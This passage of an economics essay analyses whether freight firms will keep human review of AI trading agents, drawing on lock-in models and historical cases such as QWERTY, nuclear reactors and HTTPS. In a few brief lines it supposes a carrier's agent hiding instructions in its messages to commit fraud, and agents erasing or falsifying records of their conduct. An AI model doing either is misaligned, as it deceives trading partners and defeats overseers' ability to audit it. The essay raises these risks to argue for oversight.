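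An adapter can also affect which technology wins. David and Bunn (1991) examined the rotary converter, which connected direct-current and alternating-current systems in the American power industry between 1890 and 1910, in *L'économie des passerelles technologiques et l'évolution des réseaux*. The converter worked in either direction, so it favoured neither system technically. Yet Berg (1988) recounts in *Technical Standards and Technological Change in the Telecommunications Industry* that it led to the adoption of alternating current for generating and transmitting power.

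The freight broker could have a similarly lopsided effect. Shippers that need review could use the broker to buy in the fast market, so carriers that keep their offers open for a day would lose the customers who valued this. More carriers would then shorten their offers, and human review would come to depend on the broker. Berg adds that adapters can weaken the incentive to agree on a standard. Here, shippers with a tolerable broker would have less reason to press for longer offers.

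In *Converters, Compatibility, and the Control of Interfaces*, Farrell and Saloner (1992) likewise found that converters can make a market's outcome worse. They also found that the only supplier of a technology may have an incentive to make conversion costly. The owner of a dominant freight platform could do this by charging brokers extra or forbidding them to resell bookings.

### Does review reduce compatibility at all?

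In the ten-firm example, a firm that adds review becomes incompatible with every partner that has none. This is plausible only if the partners cannot wait for an answer. If a clerk checks the agent's plan before it asks for offers, or reviews the day's bookings while the company can still cancel them, the carriers notice no difference. With no network effect working against it, the firm keeps its 9 and gains 5 from review, for an immediate total of 14 whatever the others do.

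A rule that all carriers hold their offers for an hour would have much the same effect for any firm that can review a deal within that time. In Katz and Shapiro's model, expectations about who will win stop mattering once all products are compatible, and only one outcome remains. Under such a rule, each freight firm could decide whether to pay for reviewers. The waiting times that agent protocols allow are therefore important evidence.

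Compatibility also matters more for some parts of review than for others. A pause in a negotiation directly affects the trading partner. A company can write readable records for its own clerks without asking other firms, unless the reasons it needs to record are in the carrier's system. Other firms affect the supply of skilled reviewers less directly, through demand for training courses, which are cheaper and easier to find when many companies want them.

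Most companies would review only some of their deals, which further weakens the case for lock-in. Suppose the contracts most worth checking make up a tenth of a firm's trade, and reviewing them provides 4 of the 5 that full review is worth. Even if the firm lost all of those contracts by pausing, it would have 9 − 0.9 + 4 = 12.1, which is more than the 9 it has without review, so it would add review even if no other firm did. If those contracts made up half of its trade, it would have only 9 − 4.5 + 4 = 8.5 and would not add review alone. Large yearly contracts probably leave more time for an answer than one-off loads do. Even for one-off loads, project44's agent only makes recommendations to staff, which suggests that some carriers wait, since the recommendations would otherwise be of little use.

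Where partners really can't wait, the ten-firm example may be too favourable to review. It assumes that when one firm adds review, the firm and each partner lose equally from the mismatch between them. But a carrier whose offer lapses can sell the same space to another buyer a minute later. If a firm without review always gets 9, a firm gains by adding review only after five others have done so, and the firms still without it lose nothing that might push them to follow.

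Speed could also make the review-ready market unstable. Suppose all ten firms have review, and a firm that drops it can still trade with everyone and takes loads worth 6 from its slower rivals. It would get 9 + 6 = 15 instead of 14, so every firm would be tempted to drop review. Switching to review on the same day would not prevent this, because firms would abandon the agreement as soon as they were free to. They would need a rule with penalties, and someone outside the group to enforce it.

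## A model of lock-in written for delegation to AI

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends Arthur's model to people who choose between verifying AI output and accepting it as it comes.

Hila distinguishes five strategies for working with AI. In reflective augmentation, users argue with the output and adopt a conclusion only once they can defend it themselves. In collaborative synthesis, the user and the AI improve a draft over several rounds. In supervisory verification, users audit each output before using it, and in instrumental delegation, they accept it unless an error is obvious. Selective offloading mixes the other four according to the stakes, as when a freight company lets its agent book pallets but has a clerk check yearly contracts. People change strategy as they gain or lose trust, notice errors or tire of checking. Because the output is fluent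 and usually right, those who care most about volume tend to settle on accepting everything and discover errors late.

Hila then describes three outcomes for a population. In delegation lock-in, people who would rather verify AI output stop doing so because rivals who accept all of it produce more. In stratified assurance, a lasting minority goes on verifying. In high-integrity provenance, organisations impose rules for checking AI output and recording where it came from. Hila thinks open discussion among colleagues strengthens the habit of checking, while quietly watching others take shortcuts weakens it. Delegation lock-in may still break down if errors pile up and buyers can no longer tell good work from bad.

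### Falling quality and rising utility

Hila's equation covers only the path of delegation:

U(n) = P(n)/C + r·n

Here U is the utility of each person who delegates, n is the number who do so, P is the quality of the results, C is the cost of producing them, and r is what each person gains when one more joins. Arthur's original has a fixed payoff in place of P/C. In Hila's version, quality can rise at first, then fall as errors spread and people lose the ability to spot them. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, gives another reason to expect quality to fall. Copies of the same agent may make the same mistakes in many firms at once, so the mistakes don't cancel out.

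In an invented example, quality falls from the start, with P = 0.9 − 0.001n, C = 0.1 and r = 0.02. Before anyone has adopted, utility is 0.9/0.1 = 9. At 300 adopters, quality has fallen by a third to 0.6, which lowers the first term to 6, but the second term has grown to 0.02 × 300 = 6. Utility is now 12, so each adopter is better off than the first one was.

Each new adopter lowers quality P by 0.001, which reduces every user's utility by 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, but also raises that utility by r. Utility therefore rises with adoption as long as r exceeds the fall in P per adopter divided by C. This condition holds at r = 0.02 but not at r = 0.005, where utility at 300 adopters is only 6 + 1.5 = 7.5.

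The equation doesn't show lock-in with diminishing returns, although Hila presents it that way. When the condition holds, adoption still has increasing returns, at 0.01 per adopter instead of 0.02. When the condition fails, each new adopter makes delegation less attractive, which works against lock-in. Hila attributes the persistence of delegation to high exit costs, but the equation has no term for them.

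Dividing quality by cost is also a poor way to value review. If an agent's quality dropped from 0.9 to 0.5 and its cost halved, P/C would rise from 9 to 10, whether the failed bookings were 300-euro pallets or 20,000-euro contracts. And some of the damage may fall on people whose utility is not in the equation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that firms keep the gains from automation while passing the risk of catastrophic losses to others, which would be a conflict of interests rather than lock-in.

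### The missing payoff for verifying

Hila gives no matching equation for people who verify and estimates none of the quantities, so it is impossible to say whether the 300 delegators would prefer a market in which everyone verified.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single worker's payoff from verifying AI work. The worker can do a task by hand, delegate it, or delegate it and check the result. In the main example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. If checking caught 80% of the AI's errors and the worker redid those tasks, the success rate would be 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 86%. The worker weighs the value of that improvement against the effort of checking and redoing. The best choice can change abruptly, so a small drop in a worker's ability to spot errors may lead them to stop checking and accept everything. A worker who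 loses less from a failure than the employer does may also stop checking while the employer still wants it done. The model does not account for what other workers or firms do.

The two approaches can be roughly combined. Suppose there are 300 firms, and verified work has a constant quality of 0.96 at a cost of 0.15, which makes it worth 6.4. Suppose also that each verifying firm gains r from every firm that verifies, just as delegating firms gain from one another.

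| Payoff to each firm, or to the firm acting alone | r = 0.02 | r = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 firms verify | 12.4 | 7.9 |
| One firm delegates, the rest verify | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| All 300 firms delegate | 12.0 | 7.5 |
| One firm verifies, the rest delegate | 6.4 | 6.4 |

At r = 0.02, the market is stable both when all firms verify and when all delegate. Each firm is 0.4 better off when all verify, but when all delegate, no firm gains by switching alone. This is a coordination failure, like the one in the ten-firm market. At r = 0.005, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by delegating, whatever the others do, so they all end up with 7.5 when they could have had 7.9 if all verified.

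Hila describes the choice between verifying and delegating as a prisoner's dilemma and ranks the payoffs accordingly. A prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium, but Arthur's lock-in requires at least two, because early events must determine which one is reached. In a prisoner's dilemma, the firms would stop verifying even if they had all started out doing it. Hila also describes a coordination game, but it concerns norms for disclosing AI use within small groups.

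Neither column applies if agents with an approval step are fully compatible with agents that have none. All 300 firms then contribute to the same network, which at r = 0.02 is worth 6 to each. Delegating yields 15 − 0.01n and verifying yields 12.4, so firms stop switching to delegation once 260 have switched, and the other 40 keep verifying. The result looks like stratified assurance. No firm is locked in, since each gets 12.4, the same as it would if every firm verified.

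Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other buyers have. Some agents may collaborate best with their own type, which would produce the kind of network effect that Hila assumes. Others may do best against a different type, perhaps by exploiting it. If fast agents took loads from slower rivals, for example, they would push the freight market towards a prisoner's dilemma.

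### Temporary help or permanent enforcement

Suppose the 300 delegating firms agree to start verifying on the same day. Each gains 0.4 in either column of the table. At r = 0.02, a firm that alone went back to delegating would drop from 12.4 to 9, so the agreement holds without enforcement. At r = 0.005, that firm would rise from 7.9 to 9, so the agreement would fail unless someone enforced it.

The same difference affects what a regulator must do. At r = 0.005, a penalty of 1.1 on each delegating firm makes verifying the better choice whatever the others do, but firms will return to delegating whenever the penalty ends. At r = 0.02, the penalty has to be about 5.6 to get the first firm to verify, but it can end once about 190 firms verify, because the rest then gain by verifying too. A regulator who mistook the first case for the second would end the penalty, and firms would return to delegating.

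Two models of firms replacing staff with AI show the same contrast. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, start from the premise that workers are also customers. Suppose ten firms can each save 30,000 euros by automating a job, and each lost job reduces their combined sales by 40,000 euros. A firm bears only 4,000 euros of the sales lost through its own decision, so it automates. When all ten do so, each saves 30,000 euros and loses 40,000. Each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do, so a non-binding agreement cannot help. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem.

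In *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), firms that automate also reduce one another's customers, but two outcomes can be stable. The firms, such as law practices and design studios, either keep a team of specialists on fixed salaries or automate much of the team's work and pay for AI by use. A team earns a higher margin on each sale, so it needs a large market to cover its cost. If it adds 10 cents per euro of sales and costs an extra 100,000 euros, it is worth keeping at sales of 1.1 million euros but not at 900,000. The salaries that other firms pay can raise sales enough to make a team worth keeping. A transfer from automated firms to firms with teams can restore the teams, and the payments fall to zero once every firm has one.

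Verification is only one of several things those teams provide, so the result doesn't carry over directly to review. Banerjee and Wang also find that recovery isn't always worth its cost. When few teams are left and rebuilding them is expensive, it may be best to let automation continue. In intermediate cases, it may be best to keep the surviving teams without rebuilding the others.

If review in freight is a prisoner's dilemma, someone has to be able to see which companies have dropped review. Hadfield and Koh discuss institutions that could help, most of which don't exist yet for AI agents. Governments could require each agent to be registered to a legally accountable person or company, or license agents to trade only on approved platforms that allow monitoring. With records of past conduct, companies could refuse to deal with those that broke an agreement, though agents might erase or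 falsify the records.

With such records, trading partners might do some of the enforcing themselves. Hila recalls the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and a strategy of responding in kind did well. Hila expects cooperation to be easier in small groups, where members can talk easily and cheating has serious consequences. A few dozen freight companies that trade every week are better placed to cooperate than thousands that seldom meet.

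### Whether the skill to verify comes back

Hila argues that delegation gradually weakens people's ability to evaluate results, but does not model what happens when they try to start verifying again. Several other models from 2026 include recovery, but most compare using AI with working unaided, and none has shown that real workplaces behave as modeled.

In Lambiotte (2026), *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, simulated workers copy more successful colleagues. Their skill grows with practice and fades when they rely on AI. The value of unaided work equals the worker's skill, which is at most 1. A population of experts takes up AI only if AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost the skill, the population returns to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32. Above that threshold, anyone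 who tries to return starts with almost no skill and tends to give up before regaining enough to be worth copying. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold to 0.49, which makes returning easier. The speed of forgetting doesn't affect the threshold, but faster forgetting makes it easier for a population to slide into dependence.

A temporary advantage can cause the slide. Lambiotte raised the value of AI-assisted work from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. None of the 20 simulated populations stayed dependent on AI when the increase lasted 15 units of time, but all of them did when it lasted 17. The threshold is about four months if people reconsider their use of AI once a week, but this is only an illustration because Lambiotte did not fit the model to data. Recovery also depended on who held the remaining skill. In one set of runs, skill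 held by people still working unaided helped recovery about three times as much as the same amount held by AI users. In the freight market, a few clerks who still price loads every day might therefore help recovery more than many who no longer do.

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, add an opposing effect, which is that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things with similar tools. In their basic model, two stable states exist only if the loss of skill outweighs this effect. The effect is probably weaker in freight booking than in writing or design, because a booking doesn't have to be original.

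Verifying AI output may itself preserve skill. In *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, Krakauer (2026) treats reconstructing and verifying the output as practice, and simply accepting it as disuse. A clerk would therefore stay competent by working out why the agent chose a price, but not by only clicking "approve". A person who never learned the task ends up dependent once the tool's availability exceeds about 0.38, where 1 means always available, while the threshold for a well-trained person is about 0.87. Clerks hired after the agents arrived would therefore be the most at risk. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) likewise finds that starting skill helps determine who keeps learning, and that more capable AI widens the range of people who end up delegating permanently.

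Taking the AI away may not be enough to reverse the loss. In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), people whose ability has fallen below a critical level don't recover when the AI is withdrawn, and need retraining or protected time to practise. Prevention looks easier in *The enrichment paradox* (2026), where doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of the skill. A freight company could have its clerks price every fifth load themselves.

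## Historical cases of inferior technologies, and the dispute over them

In models, an inferior technology can remain dominant permanently. Economists have argued for forty years over whether this has ever happened in a real market, and much of the argument has been about the typewriter keyboard.

### The keyboard

David begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. In Sholes's machine, metal bars carrying the letters swung up to hit the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see the result. Bars struck in quick succession tended to jam, and Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to prevent this. (Some historians trace the layout to telegraph work instead, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The QWERTY Keyboard Will Never Die*.) The arms maker Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned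 only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival typewriters were appearing that avoided the jamming problem. One rival layout, the Ideal, had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing. David argues that this happened because touch typing had started on Remington's layout, and the three conditions described earlier then led the industry to standardize on it.

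David cited a keyboard layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s as evidence that QWERTY's dominance was a bad result. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists retrained on the Dvorak layout reportedly became fast enough to recover the cost of retraining within ten days. David concluded that the market had standardised too early on "the wrong system".

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They retold the argument for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), directing much of their criticism at a Navy study. In that study, fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's layout went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75%, while eighteen others who practised on QWERTY gained 28%. The Navy compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, but for the QWERTY group it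 compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, so some of that group's early progress counted as starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak, who held the patent on his layout, was a Navy officer at the time and apparently ran the experiment.

In 1956 Earle Strong repeated the comparison for the US government. Ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, but improved more slowly than the QWERTY group. Strong advised the government against switching.

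Strong tested only twenty typists, too few to settle which layout is better, and they already knew QWERTY, whereas a beginner has no old speed to lose. In a 1973 study at Western Electric, six typists were 2.6% faster after 104 hours of training on Dvorak's layout. At that rate, they would need to type for about 4,000 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work, to save as much time as they spent training. A beginner could get the same 2.6% without retraining. Trained typists may therefore have been right to stay with QWERTY even if Dvorak's layout is slightly better, though the study had no QWERTY group and some of the gain may have come from practice alone.

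Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the popular story that QWERTY won because of a single typing contest in Cincinnati in 1888. They found reports of many contests, and of several fast typists on rival machines, in newspapers from 1888 and 1889. Thomas Osborne, for example, typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. This evidence refutes the popular story, but it is less of a problem for David's account, because he also describes a boom in rival keyboards. In Arthur's model, too, both technologies sell until one of them gets far enough ahead.

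Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, defends the engineering of the QWERTY layout. On an 1896 Remington, fifteen pairs of letters had adjacent type bars, which were the most likely to jam. Kay counted how often these pairs occur in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* and found 158 cases, or one every 860 words. An alphabetical layout would have produced 9,649, and Dvorak's layout 5,099, or one every 27 words. Sholes seems to have given adjacent type bars to letters that rarely occur together in English.

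Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined about 600 letters and other papers of Sholes and the promoter James Densmore. They argue that the partners kept this rule as a trade secret, but their main evidence is that the papers hardly mention the layout. Densmore wrote in an 1872 letter that changing the keyboard made little difference, but that "it is better to have them all alike". That remark fits David's account at least as well as theirs.

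Kay's counts are good evidence against the claim that QWERTY was badly designed. David's complaint was that it outlived its purpose, and the later machines matter more to that argument. Galbraith and Kay point out that the later machines could jam too, and that typing schools often certified people at 30 or 40 words a minute, so extra speed brought little reward. They also rate QWERTY above Dvorak's layout for alternating between hands, but they checked only the ten most common letter pairs and the five most common triples. Their best evidence is that hardly anyone changes the layout on a computer, even though doing so doesn't require a new keyboard. Either the gain is too small to bother with or habit is too strong, and in both cases typists are no longer waiting for one another to switch.

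David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replied that path dependence doesn't by itself imply inefficiency. David also wrote that the aim had always been to bring history into economics, and that an obsession with inefficiency had nothing to do with it. But the 1985 article called QWERTY the wrong system, and the reply deliberately avoids historical cases, so it doesn't restore the Navy study's credibility. Although QWERTY is good evidence that an early choice can last for 150 years, it remains poor evidence that such a choice is costly.

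### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis agree that early choices often last. They object to treating every lasting choice as a mistake, so they divide path dependence into three degrees.

First-degree path dependence is harmless. Someone who starts parting their hair on the left may do so for life and lose nothing. Leaving out human review of pallets that aren't worth checking is also a first-degree case.

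In the second degree, people regret the choice but could not have known better. Suppose freight companies had dropped human review before anyone realised that a carrier's agent could hide instructions in its messages. They would regret it once the first fraud came to light, but their choice would have been sensible given what they knew.

The third degree is avoidable. Somebody knew, or could have found out, that a better arrangement was feasible and worth its cost, but it still didn't come about. Freight companies would be in this position if they knew about the hidden instructions but each dropped review for fear of losing loads to the others, even though an affordable agreement would have left them all better off.

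A market can move from second-degree to third-degree path dependence. Liebowitz and Margolis also count a case as third-degree if people now understand that switching would be worth its cost and still don't switch. Companies that dropped human review in good faith in 2026 could therefore be making an avoidable error by 2030, even though their ignorance in 2026 excuses the original choice.

Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree path dependence is rare because anyone who notices it can make money by ending it. An investor could buy the rights to the neglected technology while they are cheap, then promote it. This might work for a patented machine, but nobody can own the practice of having an AI agent ask a person before it signs a contract.

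They count the cost of reaching an agreement like any other cost. In the ten-firm market, a joint move to review gained each firm 5 units, or 50,000 euros in all if one unit is worth 1,000 euros. If the agreement would cost 60,000 euros to negotiate and police, the firms are right, on this view, to keep designs without review.

That calculation includes only the firms. Suppose working without review also costs their customers 20,000 euros in spoiled food. A joint move would then gain 70,000 euros in total and cost 60,000, but the firms would gain only 50,000, so they would not move. Liebowitz and Margolis's definition allows for this because it counts the benefits to society as a whole, and they mention missing markets and people not yet born as possible reasons for failure. The customers could offer the firms the 10,000-euro difference, but thousands of small customers would find it hard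 to organise.

Liebowitz and Margolis would ask whether any remedy's benefits exceed all its costs, including the cost of running it. A legal requirement might pass this test where a private agreement fails. If a regulator could bring about the same change for 40,000 euros, society would be 30,000 euros better off. Whether keeping the existing technology is efficient therefore depends partly on who could coordinate a switch and at what cost.

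### VHS and Betamax

Liebowitz and Margolis offer home video recorders as a counter-case. Sony launched Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. Its cassette was the size of a paperback and at first recorded only one hour. The rival VHS cassette was larger, and the VHS machines that the American company RCA began selling in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours, enough for a football game. VHS overtook Betamax in the United States within months, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. In four reviews by *Consumer Reports*, VHS won twice, Betamax won once, and one was a tie, although people often remember Betamax as having the better picture.

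An early lead doesn't always last. But most households in 1977 had no video recorder to replace, and buyers could see in the shop why a longer tape was better. Human review is harder to sell, because a company learns its value only when a rare bad deal goes through without it.

### Nuclear reactors

The history of nuclear reactors is closer to the question of human review because one complaint about the winning design is that it was less safe. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that light-water reactors dominate the market although they are "considered inferior" to other types. Cowan's main explanation is that the US Navy adopted them early and developed them heavily, which gave them a long head start when a civilian power market appeared.

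A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel, and most types also need a moderator, which slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Canada developed reactors that use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Britain and France began with reactors that used gas as the coolant and graphite as the moderator.

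The Navy needed a reactor that would fit inside a submarine, and a water-cooled core can produce a lot of power in a small space. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955 with a light-water reactor from Westinghouse. Westinghouse and the Navy's reactor engineers then built a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which began producing electricity in 1957. Power stations didn't need such a compact reactor, but the light-water reactor was the only type electricity companies could buy that had years of naval engineering behind it.

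Public money and low prices widened the lead. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Industry Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) describes a demonstration programme in which the Atomic Energy Commission, the government's nuclear development agency, brought manufacturers and electricity companies together to create a market. From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse offered complete plants at a fixed price, which spared buyers the risk of cost overruns and won both companies their first full-scale commercial orders. Because demand for electricity was growing fast, many buyers wanted large plants and didn't wait for other designs to mature.

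These fixed prices fit poorly with the argument of Liebowitz and Margolis, who expect the owners of a better technology to win by subsidising its first buyers. General Electric and Westinghouse did subsidise their first buyers, and lost a great deal of money on the early plants, but the technology they supported was already ahead. Such subsidies help whichever design has the richest sponsor. AI agents without human review could gain the same advantage if the largest vendors sold them at a loss.

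Light-water reactors then spread abroad. France gave up its gas-cooled design in 1969 and built light-water reactors under an American licence. But the lock-in was never complete. Britain kept building gas-cooled reactors into the 1980s and Canada stayed with heavy water, designs that their governments had funded.

Experience with a design also reduces uncertainty about it. Cowan included this effect in a 1991 model, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise. Suppose a light-water plant reliably costs 100, while a gas-cooled plant will turn out to cost either 80 or 130, with equal probability. The gas-cooled plant costs 105 on average, so a company that needs one plant buys light water. Someone planning twenty plants would build one gas-cooled plant first to learn its cost. If it cost 80, they would build all twenty that way and save 400. If it cost 130, they would lose 30 and go back to light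 water. The experiment is worth 185 on average, but no single buyer will pay for it, because most of the benefit goes to later buyers. A freight company that spends a year testing a new way to review contracts has the same difficulty, because it pays for the test and its competitors learn from the result.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this would be third-degree path dependence, since a central planner could order the experiment. The Atomic Energy Commission was well placed to order it and did pay for work on other designs. Light-water reactors still became dominant, so either the experiments were too small or the alternatives were not good enough.

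Supporters of gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors claimed several advantages for them over light-water reactors. Gas can run hotter than water, so a gas-cooled plant can turn more of its heat into electricity. If the cooling fails, the large mass of graphite in a gas-cooled reactor warms slowly and gives operators more time, whereas the fuel in a light-water reactor can start to melt within hours. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium and be refueled without shutting down. Arthur's 1989 article notes that, according to much of the engineering literature, gas-cooled reactors would have been the better type if they had received equal development.

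Gas-cooled reactors never had as much development as light-water reactors, so it is hard to test the claim that they would have been better. Some of the gas-cooled plants that were built performed badly. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado closed in 1989 after ten years of frequent breakdowns, and Dungeness B in England, ordered in 1965, produced no power until 1983. This record could mean that the technology was inferior, or that nobody had spent enough time improving it. Liebowitz and Margolis make a similar point about electric cars. Nobody can confirm or refute the claim that electric cars would be better today if engineers had worked on them since 1900, because nobody knows what those engineers would have learned.

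The claim that light water is inferior therefore rests largely on engineers' judgement of what other reactors might have become. Later writers have sometimes put it more strongly. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety*, for example, argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. Yet manufacturers have since designed light-water reactors that can cool themselves for three days without outside power or action by the operators. Engineers could evidently gain some of the missing safety by improving the dominant design, though this took decades.

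In 1957 Congress limited how much the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident, so an electricity company comparing two reactors could ignore part of the harm that each might do to people nearby. Even if a safer design was available, it may have failed to sell partly because the companies' interests conflicted with the public's.

For AI agents, the most useful part of Cowan's account is the influence of the first big customer. The Navy chose a reactor for submarines, and electricity companies with different needs ended up using it. Companies that buy cheap, routine transport could have the same influence on freight agents. The comparison is weaker for switching to another design later, because a nuclear plant costs billions and runs for forty years or more, while an approval step is software.

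### Choosing cases by their outcome

A good case history can show how lock-in happens by establishing who bought first, what the makers learned from those sales, and why later buyers followed. Researchers can then test whether the steps in a model resemble what people did.

Such histories cannot show how common lock-in is, because writers picked the keyboard and the reactor because of how they turned out. Suppose 1,000 technologies compete with rivals and ten become locked in. If historians write about those ten and two others where users escaped, a reader will find lock-in in ten of the twelve cases, although the true rate is 1%. David admitted in 1985 that the keyboard story alone "does not establish how much of the world works this way".

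The critics' evidence has the same weakness. Liebowitz and Margolis took the examples of the keyboard and the video recorder from their opponents' writings, and showing that two famous ones are poor is weak evidence about the rest. In the Reason article they also list products that gave way to better ones, such as typewriters to computers, but these too were chosen for their outcome. Some lock-ins may also go unnoticed because the better design was abandoned before anyone developed it far enough to compare.

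A fair count of how often inferior technologies become locked in would start with a list of technologies made before anyone knew how they would fare. Researchers can still do this for AI agents. They could list the industries now adopting agents, record how much human review companies keep and what it would cost a single company to add more, and check every industry on the list again in ten years, including those where nothing went wrong.

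## Historical cases of safeguards added after a network had formed

Several large networks formed without a safeguard that their users later wanted. Websites sent passwords across the internet unencrypted, American shops took payment cards that thieves could easily copy, and some counties counted votes on machines that kept no paper record. People eventually added most of the missing safeguards. These cases can show who started the repair, how long it took and how much of the problem remained, but not how often repairs succeed, because any such list favours networks where somebody noticed the problem and acted on it.

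### Encrypted web pages

When a browser loads a page over HTTP, anyone on the path between it and the website can read or alter the page. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and lets the browser confirm which site it has reached. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and logins. Twenty years later, browsers still loaded 55–70% of pages over plain HTTP, according to *Let's Encrypt* by Aas, Barnes and colleagues. By then governments were using the unencrypted traffic for surveillance and censorship, and some internet providers were inserting advertisements into it.

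Browsers already supported HTTPS, so the main obstacles were for websites. A site needs a certificate, a file in which an organisation that browsers trust (a certificate authority) vouches for the site's identity. In 2015 the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one domain. Installing it often took an administrator more than an hour and had to be repeated every year or so. About 20% of trusted certificates expired before anyone renewed them.

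Aas and colleagues set up Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that opened to the public in December 2015 and issues certificates for free. A program on the web server shows that it controls the domain, fetches the certificate and later renews it. The certificates last only 90 days, partly to push site owners to automate renewal. IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates, so they worked in existing browsers from the start. By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates. It had spent only about $3 million in the previous year, and it could work so cheaply because no employee checks or approves a certificate.

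Browser makers meanwhile made HTTP less attractive. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began marking HTTP pages that asked for passwords or card numbers as "Not secure". VentureBeat's *Chrome will start marking all HTTP sites as not secure in July* (2018) reports that Google extended the label that October to HTTP pages where users had entered data, and planned to cover every HTTP page from July 2018. Google's *A milestone for Chrome security* dates the announcement of the full plan to nearly two years before that last step, so site owners had plenty of notice.

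HTTPS adoption was rising quickly before most of these warnings appeared. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that among 100 leading sites outside Google, the number using HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 in the year to February 2017. Among roughly a million sites, many of them small, the share offering HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40% in ten months. Felt and colleagues attribute the large sites' move to public demand and new browser features that work only over HTTPS, and the small sites' move to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. Google's search ranking also gave HTTPS sites a slight advantage, and the White House required HTTPS for federal websites. These influences overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

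Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) report in *HTTPS by default* that the share of Chrome page loads using HTTPS climbed from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off. The Internet Security Research Group (2025), which runs Let's Encrypt, gives a lower share for Firefox users worldwide, rising from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and staying there since. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic is on private networks. Millions of home routers share the address 192.168.0.1, and since nobody owns it, no authority can certify it. Thompson and colleagues also contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP traffic and found that for many of them switching wasn't especially hard but had been overlooked.

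In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before it opens a public site without HTTPS. In *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain that the old label was too weak because users often overlook it and it appears only after the browser has exposed their data. The new prompt pauses for the user's decision, whereas the label was closer to a log that someone might read later.

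Google could add a prompt before Chrome opens an HTTP page because such pages had become rare. In a trial, the median user saw fewer than one prompt a week, partly because Chrome doesn't repeat the prompt for sites a person visits regularly. In 2015, a prompt for every HTTP page would have interrupted people on about half the pages they opened. Freight companies could likewise use automatic checks to make exceptions rare, then bring back human review for those that remain. If the checks cleared 98% of a company's 500 daily bookings, its clerks would have ten to review.

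### Secure names and routes

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a machine. Its original design gives visitors no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one, so an attacker can send them to the wrong machine. With an extension called DNSSEC, a domain's owner signs its records, and the server that looks up names for the visitor checks the signature. The current version dates from 2005, and the system's operators signed its top level, the root, in July 2010. By early 2017 more than 90% of top-level domains, such as .com, supported DNSSEC, but only about 1% of the names under .com used it.

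In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter model a security technology's benefit to each user as depending on who else has adopted it. They assume that this benefit doesn't fall as more users join and that the cost of adopting stays constant. A user gains by adopting once the benefit exceeds the cost. If a lone adopter gets almost nothing, users can get stuck in the same way as the ten freight firms.

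With DNSSEC, websites benefit from signing only if visitors' resolvers check signatures, and resolver operators benefit from checking only if sites sign. Suppose signing costs a website 10 a year and is worth 40 if every visitor's resolver checks signatures. Suppose checking costs a resolver's operator 6 a year and is worth 30 if every site signs. If only 5% of sites sign and 5% of visitors have a resolver that checks, the site would pay 10 for a benefit of 2, and the operator would pay 6 for a benefit of 1.5. Neither adopts, although universal adoption would leave the site 30 better off and the operator 24. Signing covers its cost once a quarter of visitors have checking resolvers, and checking covers its cost once a fifth of sites sign.

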